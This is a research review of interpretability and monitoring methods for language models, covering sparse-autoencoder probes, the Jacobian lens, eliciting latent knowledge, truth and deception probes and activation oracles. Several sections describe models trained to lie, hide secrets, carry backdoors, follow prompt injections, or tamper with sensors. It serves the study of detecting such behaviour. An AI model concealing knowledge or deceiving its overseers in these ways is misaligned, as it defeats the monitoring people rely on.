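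If SAE features match the concepts a model uses more closely than neurons do, a probe that reads a few of them should need less data and work better on unfamiliar inputs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that read the model's raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

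Trying more methods makes it likelier that one of them wins by luck. In most conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method on validation data, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. For label noise and distribution shift, where validation data would mislead, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. These are their results for Gemma-2-9B:

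| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | – | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Language, names or style, on eight tasks | Usually worse |

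In the scarce and imbalanced conditions, the SAE probes scored best on the validation data for up to 40 tasks, so the selection procedure could choose them, but they did no better on the test data.

This counts against SAEs as a tool, but it doesn't show that models lack sparse features, since the dictionaries may be bad at finding them. Better evidence about sparsity is that probes improved when they could use more SAE features and when the dictionary had more features active at once. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, gave their SAE probes 1,024 features because the gains from adding more level off only at around 512. Their main dictionary for Gemma-2-9B had 16,384 features, with 408 active at a time. That is 2.5% of the dictionary, but still a lot of features for one token. A larger dictionary with 259 active features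 did worse.

Hundreds of SAE features therefore help to decode something as ordinary as whether an email is spam. The model may spread the concept over hundreds of dimensions, or the extra features may only correct for the faults of the best ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found signs of both. They took three tasks on which SAE probes had performed poorly under distribution shift, and asked a language model to rank each probe's eight features by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe. On the third, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

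The practical problem that SAEs were supposed to help with may also have a simpler remedy. When Tyagi and Heimersheim had ten or fewer examples of spam, just adding many non-spam emails improved their five best probes by an average of 0.045 on a measure of ranking accuracy where chance is 0.5.

### Whether different dictionaries agree

An SAE's list of features would be more convincing if another SAE found the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B that differed only in their random starting weights. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and only around 30% of them were shared across runs. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found that larger SAEs contained features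 that smaller ones had missed, and that a second SAE could break a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany".

Longon and colleagues offer evidence that different networks can share features even when their neurons look different. A neuron in one network might represent a single feature, while its best match in another network mixes that feature equally with two others. If the features are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent the feature.

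To see whether this happens in practice, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, but nearly all their neurons combined the shared features differently. Comparing SAE features instead of neurons greatly raised the measured match for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the match for the pair with eight, perhaps because those two networks had kept few of the same features. They also report a closer match between image networks, and between image networks and recordings from human brains, when SAE features replace neurons.

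Dictionary size may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the small networks, each SAE had exactly 64 slots, one for every true feature. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and with the wrong number, two runs could split or merge the same features differently. Two models may therefore have more in common than a comparison of neurons suggests, but the size of a dictionary is weak evidence of how many features they have.

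### Recovering separate variables

A linear probe can recover every latent variable from a representation even when no single activation corresponds to any of them. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions one can recover the variables separately, without labels and without training a network to reconstruct the input.

They start with a network that learns to give successive video frames similar representations. An earlier theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero assumes that the frames depend on d independent, normally distributed latent variables, and that each variable has correlation ρ with its value in the next frame. If the network's d activations are also independent and normally distributed, the average squared distance between successive representations is at least 2(1 − ρ)d. The network reaches this minimum only if h = Qz, where h is the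 activation vector, z is the vector of latent variables and Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

A linear probe on h would have a perfect R², but a change to one activation could move several objects. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a robot that tries to slide a cup and also shifts a nearby knife. Statistics of the activations can't reveal the right axes, because rotating independent normal variables with equal variance doesn't change their joint distribution.

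DSReg finds the axes using each variable's footprint, which is Zheng and colleagues' term for the parts of the observation that the variable affects. Suppose the cup's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and the knife's position affects pixel 3, for a total of three dependencies. The mixtures (cup + knife)/√2 and (cup − knife)/√2 would each affect all three pixels, making six. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest dependencies, which separates the cup from the knife. Swapping the two variables or reversing the sign of either leaves the count at three, so their order and signs remain unknown. Someone who wants to move the cup still has to identify its variable, but a few labelled examples can be enough to do that.

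The proof assumes that each variable affects a different set of pixels. One set may contain another, as when the lighting affects every pixel and a cup only some of them. If two variables affect exactly the same pixels, counting dependencies can't separate them. The proof also excludes cases where the effects of several variables on a pixel cancel out under some fixed weighting, as they can when the pixel is a linear function of those variables. In practice, DSReg estimates the dependencies with local regressions and minimises their total size, which is easier than minimising their number.

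Zheng and colleagues measured success by pairing each recovered variable with a true one and averaging the correlations. On two sets of images with eight variables each, DSReg raised this average to 0.96, from 0.63 on one and 0.59 on the other. A random rotation scored 0.64 in another of their tests, so the networks' own activations had hardly separated the variables. The R² of a linear probe stayed at 0.92 throughout. DSReg can't separate information that isn't linearly available. On dSprites, a standard set of simple shapes, linear probes could recover only about half the variance, and DSReg's average correlation was about 0.60.

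### Why the right basis helps

Separate variables are useful to a model that may use only a few inputs. Suppose that at each step one variable shrinks to 90% of its value and another to 50%:

z₁′ = 0.9z₁ and z₂′ = 0.5z₂.

For the mixtures u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the same process is

u₁′ = 0.7u₁ + 0.2u₂ and u₂′ = 0.2u₁ + 0.7u₂.

A model with one input per variable fits the first pair exactly but always leaves out a term on the second, however much data it has. When many variables are mixed together, each mixture may need all the others as inputs.

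Zheng and colleagues used simulations of moving between rooms, pushing a block and sliding a puck with a robot arm. In the editing test, they changed only the recovered variable that differed most between a start image and a goal image, then retrieved the closest image in the dataset. An edit succeeded if the intended property reached its goal while the others stayed almost the same. (In a harder version, two properties had to change.)

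The other tests used a linear model fitted to 64 recorded transitions and allowed one or two inputs per predicted variable. In the planning test, the model ranked recorded eight-action sequences by how close it predicted each would get to a goal, and the simulator ran the top-ranked one. A related test scored the model's predictions five steps ahead. In the surprise test, the experimenters replaced one property in the true next state with an implausible value and checked whether the model's prediction error revealed the change. A model in the wrong basis also makes large errors on ordinary transitions, so the implausible ones can be hard to detect.

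DSReg improved the results on all six versions of these tests. But the starting point was the simulator's true state, which Zheng and colleagues had rotated at random, so the tests show that undoing a rotation helps, not that trained networks have suitable representations. They repeated some tests on networks trained from pixels, where the gains were smaller:

| Test on networks trained from pixels | Before DSReg | After DSReg |
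|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Prediction five steps ahead, R² | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Detecting implausible changes (chance is 0.5) | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The experimenters also chose the limit on inputs. Readouts that could use all the activations did equally well with and without DSReg, because a rotation adds no information. The theorem does not show that the world is sparse, since the footprints may cover nearly every pixel as long as they differ. The strongest case for DSReg is that it reduces the number of labels a readout needs. On one set of images, a readout limited to a single activation and a handful of labelled examples improved from an R² of −0.08 to 0.88 with DSReg. All of this evidence comes from simulated or rendered scenes, so it is uncertain how much would carry over to language models.

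### Components and representations that tasks share

Features could also be few because many tasks share them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the attention heads that a GPT-2 model uses to work out who receives something in a sentence with those it uses to name the colour of an object. About 78% of the heads were the same. But both tasks require copying the right word from earlier in the prompt, so the shared heads may perform a general copying operation without representing any facts about people or objects.

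Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for shared representations in Anthropic's Claude models. They began by measuring how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts, these effects form a matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t,

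where h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying this matrix by the one that turns the last layer's activations into token scores gives a direction at layer ℓ for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. Their J-space consists of the activation vectors that one can build from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

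The J-space is sparse in that few directions are active at once. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 were typically active above chance, and they explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The number of active directions can differ from the number of ideas, though. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at a time. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 appeared after it had read only the first few, probably because it was representing the category.

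### Evidence for broad access

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether later computation can use one J-space direction for different purposes. They replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same edit changed each answer to the one for China. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the new answer the model's first choice, and doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

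The swaps also worked on concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". These swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 questions.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the representation. For each unspoken concept, they computed a direction without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split the direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed 61% of answers as intended, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the concept's J-space part fixed, swapping the remainder changed only 6%. A variable can therefore occupy many dimensions while a few of them produce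 most of its effect on a task.

The most useful experiments on reuse gave the model several tasks involving the same variable. For eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-space direction for the passage's language, for example from Spanish to French. The model then identified a Spanish passage as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

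Line lengths gave a similar result. The model tracks the number of characters in a line to break lines at the right place, but numbers appeared in the J-space only when a question required the count. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the reported length of one line from 46 to 65. When the model had to give the first letter of the count, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

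The same information can therefore exist in two forms, one that serves a single routine task and one that serves many. A probe might find the first form, and edits along the probe's direction might work perfectly on the original task, even if a new task depends on the second form. This could explain why some networks fail to reuse a decodable variable in a new task, but none of the transfer studies tested this explanation.

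Removing the J-space gave less clear results. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active directions at each token over a range of layers. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given text. Performance on translation, summarising and open trivia questions fell well below that of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the research lists simple factual recall among the tasks that do not involve the J-space, which fits poorly with the trivia result.

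Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between automatic and flexible processing. But most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose from a few options or copy from the prompt, while the affected ones require it to produce new words. The deleted directions are by definition the ones that promote words, so deleting them could impair word production itself. The researchers spared the ten most likely next tokens at each position, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

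### The global-workspace interpretation

The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has similar functions. They found no clearly separate processes feeding into it, and information passes through the layers once, while in the theory it circulates in loops. They are also unsure whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as the theory requires, and they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, concludes that the result isn't evidence for or against such experience.

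Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a response by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic during the research, and that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response.

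The main difficulty for reuse is that the lens picks directions for their effect on the model's words, and nearly every test then scores the model's words. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the method builds in some link with verbal report. The same problem affects part of their evidence for broadcasting. In the middle layers, the next processing step amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones, but a method that selects directions by their average effect on the output will tend to pick ones that later layers amplify.

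Their test of attention heads is more convincing. They planted a concept in the model's activations, then switched off the 1% of heads that seemed best suited to passing J-space content between tokens. The rate at which the model reported the concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not lower it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

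The lens also finds only concepts that have their own token, such as "France", so it misses continuous quantities such as a city's longitude. The swaps worked worst on numbers, either because the model does its arithmetic outside the J-space or because the lens finds the wrong directions for numbers. For now, the J-space is good evidence that a language model can reuse categories such as countries, but much weaker evidence that it can reuse continuous quantities.

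## Reading out what a language model knows but does not say

The Jacobian lens is meant to find concepts that a model is likely to put into words, whereas eliciting latent knowledge means recovering what the model knows but leaves out of its answers or contradicts in them. This is a hard test of reusability because the readout has to work on questions that nobody can label reliably.

### Two readouts that fit the same labels

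*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A network receives camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. An AI system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The network can predict the footage correctly only if it accounts for the tampering, so its activations should contain information that the footage doesn't show.

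Christiano and colleagues consider training a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the network's internal computation. People label the cases they are sure about. A *direct translator* would convert the network's variables into the ones people use. For example, if the network represents what is at each position in space, the translator would find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the room. A *human simulator* would work out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

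| Case | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it past the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | None, or a mistaken "yes" | No | Yes |

Both reporters fit the labels for the top two cases perfectly. They differ only on the fake diamond, which people lack the information to label correctly. If someone labels it anyway and mistakenly answers "yes", training penalizes the translator. Which reporter training finds therefore depends on its inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the labels don't rule out the simulator, not that training would always find it.

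A linear probe is so restricted that it could hardly simulate a person's reasoning by itself, but a model trained on human text probably represents what people tend to believe, and a probe could read that. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 comparison of probes, similarly warns that labelled data push probes towards what people would call correct.

### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Exactly one version should be true, so the loss for the pair is

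(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The right-hand term penalises probabilities near 0.5, since without it a probe could satisfy the left-hand term by always outputting 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
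| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bottom two rows have opposite answers but the same loss. CCS can therefore find a direction without showing which end means "true", and deciding that still takes a few labels.

Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that other prominent features can satisfy the loss equally well. The loss is zero whenever the probe gives 1 to one version of each question and 0 to the other, and for n questions there are 2ⁿ ways to do this. Suppose every question comes with a remark such as "My friend thinks the answer is yes". Exactly one version of each question agrees with the friend, so a probe for agreement with the friend has the same loss as a probe for truth. A linear probe can't produce all 2ⁿ patterns, but training may select whichever suitable feature is easiest to find. Whether a person would believe the answer is also such a feature, so CCS does not rule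 out the human simulator either.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose errors they could control. They took eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of 12 datasets. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive.

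They trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter) and tested them on Bob's hard ones (the hardest quarter). The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. As a ceiling, they used a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which scored 0.87 on her hard questions. As a floor, they used a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which scored 0.53 on the correct answers to his hard questions. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

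(AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on both versions of each question | 0.75 |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" activations | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 0.68 |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.15 |

When the questions did not get harder, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. CCS did much worse when it trained on all the questions, even though the reason to use it was that it could learn from unlabelled ones. It was also sensitive to wording. When the questions were phrased in ten or more ways, the share of the gap it recovered for Mistral 7B fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while the share for logistic regression on both versions fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. One would expect this if varied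 wording made features other than truth more prominent.

In later layers, the supervised probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the correct answer, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best score on familiar data. They also combined the probe outputs from all layers into one vector per question and flagged questions whose vectors were unusual compared with those for Alice's easy questions. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

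The models seem to have kept the correct answer in their activations whoever the prompt mentioned, even when the output didn't call for it. For sums, this is unsurprising because the model needs the true sum to work out Bob's answer. But the best probe also recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres, where Bob's rule doesn't involve latitude, and 86% on a task about whether one sentence implies another, where Bob only looks for words such as "not".

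The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge that training never targeted, since the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers in all of Alice's prompts. Alice was also never wrong, so the experiment separates the truth from what the model says, but not from what people believe.

### How far truth probes transfer

Generalising is harder for probes that aim to detect truth in general, because true statements about cities and true statements about arithmetic may have little in common. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using 18 datasets. From the middle layers on, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the new dataset. This measure is generous because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. On a dataset where the best probe reached only 62%, guessing would count as recovering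 81% of its accuracy. When a reader raised this problem in the comments, the author replied that the best probes' accuracies seemed sensible but that the report had left them out.

Two papers disagree on how well truth probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared seven datasets and found that the probe directions were largely at right angles to one another and transferred poorly between dissimilar tasks. Training on a mixture of tasks did not fix this.

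In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have both general and specialised truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or in ethics. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model dropped its own earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on every kind of data, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them.

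That joint probe could work without detecting anything the domains share. If one direction separates true from false in geography, another does so in fiction, and activations hardly vary along either direction in the other domain, then the sum of the two directions works in both. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility, and their steering experiment offers some support for it. Moving a smaller Llama model's activations along the specialised directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while moving them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. They tested the joint probe on new examples of the kinds it had trained on, and caution that it could still miss a new kind of deception.

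The same paper explains why directions that look unrelated can still transfer. If w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, their similarity is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, with no correlation between them. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98, which makes them look nearly opposite. The formula above gives 99/101, or +0.98, because the probes disagree only along the direction that hardly varies. This weakens any argument for separate truth representations that rests only on right angles between probes, but it doesn't explain the poor transfer that *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* also found.

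Ying and colleagues report that this similarity predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If the probe trained on those data is nearly always right, another probe whose outputs correlate with it must do well too. Computing the similarity also requires labels from the new domain, which are missing when people can't check the answers.

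### Negation, counting and wording

A probe can transfer to a new topic and still fail when statements are negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, so the probes ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. They may have detected whether the city and the country belonged together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

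Counting was harder. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The information was available, but in a form that the probe trained on two cities couldn't recover. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model itself could answer these questions, so some of the weaker results, such as those on arithmetic with three operations, may have occurred because the model couldn't do the task.

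Adding a question to the prompt about whether a statement was correct also changed the probe directions. For simple facts, they became nearly perpendicular to those fitted without the question. But transfer from arithmetic to facts improved. A probe trained on sums with two operations averaged 0.96 on simple facts with the question in the prompt, and generalised only weakly without it. Asking for a judgement may lead the model to represent correctness more uniformly. That would help a monitor, but it would also mean that the question partly creates the uniformity.

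Sometimes the wording alone explains how a probe transfers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the best-known truth probes, which Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, with classifiers that see only short runs of words. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, such a classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The published probe for Llama-2-13B got 7% right, so it behaved almost like the wording-only classifier. The probe for Llama-2-70B got 55% right, which is far above the wording-only score but barely better than guessing.

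### Deception probes and larger models

One of the researchers behind those probes also reported, in a comment on the 2024 comparison, that truth probes transferred better as Llama-2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The same trend does not appear in a study of deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 models of four sizes on three datasets. In one, the system prompt told the model to give false answers. Another used role-play, and the third contained answers that contradicted what the model otherwise seemed to believe. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own dataset, but transfer was poor:

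| Model size | Average over all transfers | Role-play to false answers | Role-play to contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 4 billion | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 12 billion | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 27 billion | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

Kumar concludes that types of deception become more distinct in larger models. However, the averages rise before they fall. A later analysis in the same paper should reproduce the figures for the two largest models, but it gives 0.71 and 0.60 instead of 0.58 and 0.42. These problems cast doubt on the trend but not on the poor transfer.

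A similar problem affects the paper's most striking result. When the 27-billion-parameter model had to answer in the style of a pirate, a poet or six other characters, its probe's average score fell to 0.485. That probe read layer 27. In a later experiment, a probe trained on the same kind of data but reading layer 34 averaged about 0.92 on the same styles, so most of the drop came from the choice of layer. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four from 0.92 to 0.98.

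The probes also may not detect deception. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive in the false-answer dataset, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions, and the probe scored these examples as highly as successful lies. Kumar accepts that the probe probably detects the instruction to lie, which separated the two classes in training. That could still help spot a model acting under such instructions, but the signal is much closer to a feature of the prompt than to a general store of knowledge.

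Kumar also rejects the idea that one direction carries the signal, because a probe limited to the principal component with the most variance scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, since the full logistic regression also uses a single direction, though not the one with the most variance, and it scored at least 0.998.

### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) decodes whole statements from a model's activations. The aim is to show *what* the model represents as true, which a single direction for truth can't do. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method aims to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

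Detecting the two names and the two jobs isn't enough, because the same four items would be present if Greg were the physicist. Linear probes on pictures of two cartoon faces had the same problem matching features to faces. Feng and colleagues solve it with a *binding subspace*, a set of directions along which the activations for "Greg" resemble those for "nurse" but not those for "physicist". Suppose that in a two-dimensional version the coordinates are:

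| Token | Coordinates | Inner product with Greg | Inner product with Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | (1, 0) | – | – |
| Laura | (0, 1) | – | – |
| nurse | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| physicist | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Matching each name to the job with the larger inner product gives the right pairs. The probes identify the concepts at each token, and the binding subspace shows which concepts belong together.

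Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The decoded statements stayed faithful to the text in three settings where the model's answers did not: when the text contained instructions meant to hijack the model (a prompt injection), when the model had a backdoor (a planted fault that makes it answer wrongly), and when gender bias distorted its answers.

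This is better evidence of a general representation than a high score on a new set of true and false statements, because one set of probes can combine names and jobs into many different statements. The transfer to Spanish also makes it unlikely that the probes rely on English word order. But a person or another program could read all the facts in the prompt, so the method recovers what the model has extracted from a text, which is easier than recovering something people can't check. And if the answer is wrong while the representation is right, either the later layers didn't use the representation or something else overrode it. In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the representation may have been inert when a monitor would need it most.

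### Activation oracles

All these probes need a new set of labels for each variable. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025, building on an earlier method called LatentQA. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, where the experimenter inserts the activation vectors, followed by a question in words.

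Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on three kinds of task:

- questions about how a model would behave, given activations from conversations in which its instructions told it, for example, to talk like a pirate
- yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment
- predicting the text before or after the token from which an activation came, which needs no human labels

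They then tried the oracles on four auditing tests unlike the training tasks. Three used models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One model gives hints about a secret word without saying it, another hides what it knows about the user's gender, and the third conceals an extra constraint on its answers. In the fourth test, the oracle had to describe the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on every test except the hidden constraint, which researchers could get the model to reveal just by prompting it.

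The secret-word result is hard to explain as guesswork from the visible text. The activations came from the marker that opens the model's reply, before the model had written any hint, and the oracle had trained only on the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the secret. But that fine-tuning made the secret word necessary for almost everything the model wrote, so the test shows that the readout is flexible but doesn't show that the model stores information it was never trained to use.

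The main worry with an oracle, as with any powerful probe, is that it can supply the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. The oracle began as a copy of Llama, so it contains everything the original learned. Given Llama's activations for "Lagos", it could identify the city, retrieve the longitude from its own weights and report it correctly. That answer would show only that the activations identify Lagos, not that they encode its longitude.

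High scores on new tasks don't remove this worry. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the training recipe on Qwen2.5-7B. On classification tasks left out of training, the oracle was 92.5% accurate at identifying a text's language, 85.3% at identifying a news story's topic and 84.1% at telling singular from plural, where guessing gives 50%. The paper takes this as a sign that the oracle had learned to read activations in general. But an oracle that had only learned to reconstruct the text and then classify it would also score well.

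*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses a more targeted check. It gives the oracle activations for the same tokens from different earlier contexts and tests whether the answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that relied only on the tokens would fail, and improved training raised the score. Passing shows that the oracle uses information about the context, but the oracle could still infer something from that information that the original model never did. To rule this out, someone could edit the variable the oracle reports in the original model and test whether the model's behaviour and the oracle's answer change together.

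An oracle's failure is also hard to interpret, because a "no" may mean only that the oracle can't express the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts.

Oracles also give no measure of confidence with their answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word test, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Listing the possible words in advance and having the oracle score each one gave the best confidence estimates and the most accurate answers. However, the auditor must already know roughly what the secret might be, and the oracle becomes more like an ordinary classifier.

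A method can also score well by repeating a common guess that is sometimes right. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, a related method had to describe what distinguished fine-tuned models, each with its own word. For Qwen2.5-7B, 40% of the descriptions of models with other words mentioned "book", which, according to the paper, explains why the method seemed to do so well on the model whose word was "book". *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes measuring a description's usefulness by what someone can predict from it without seeing the source text, and separately checking each claim against that text to measure how much is invented.

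### Probes after further training

Developers keep training their models, so a monitor fitted to one version has to work on the next. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For each version, Nabi fitted directions that separated prompts asking for reasoning from prompts asking for a remembered fact. The directions from the two versions had an average cosine of only about 0.45, and as little as 0.17 in one of the middle layers. A new probe fitted after the training still had an AUROC of 1.00, so the model kept the information even though the direction that best separated the prompts had changed.

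Nabi sensibly concludes that researchers shouldn't assume a direction stays fixed. But the paper does not report how well the old direction works on the new activations, and the cosine alone isn't enough to determine this. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so 0.45 is a substantial overlap. Suppose the two groups of prompts are eight standard deviations apart along the new direction, and the activations within each group vary equally in all directions. Along the old direction, the groups would still be 3.6 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Real activations vary very unequally across directions, so the true AUROC could be much lower.

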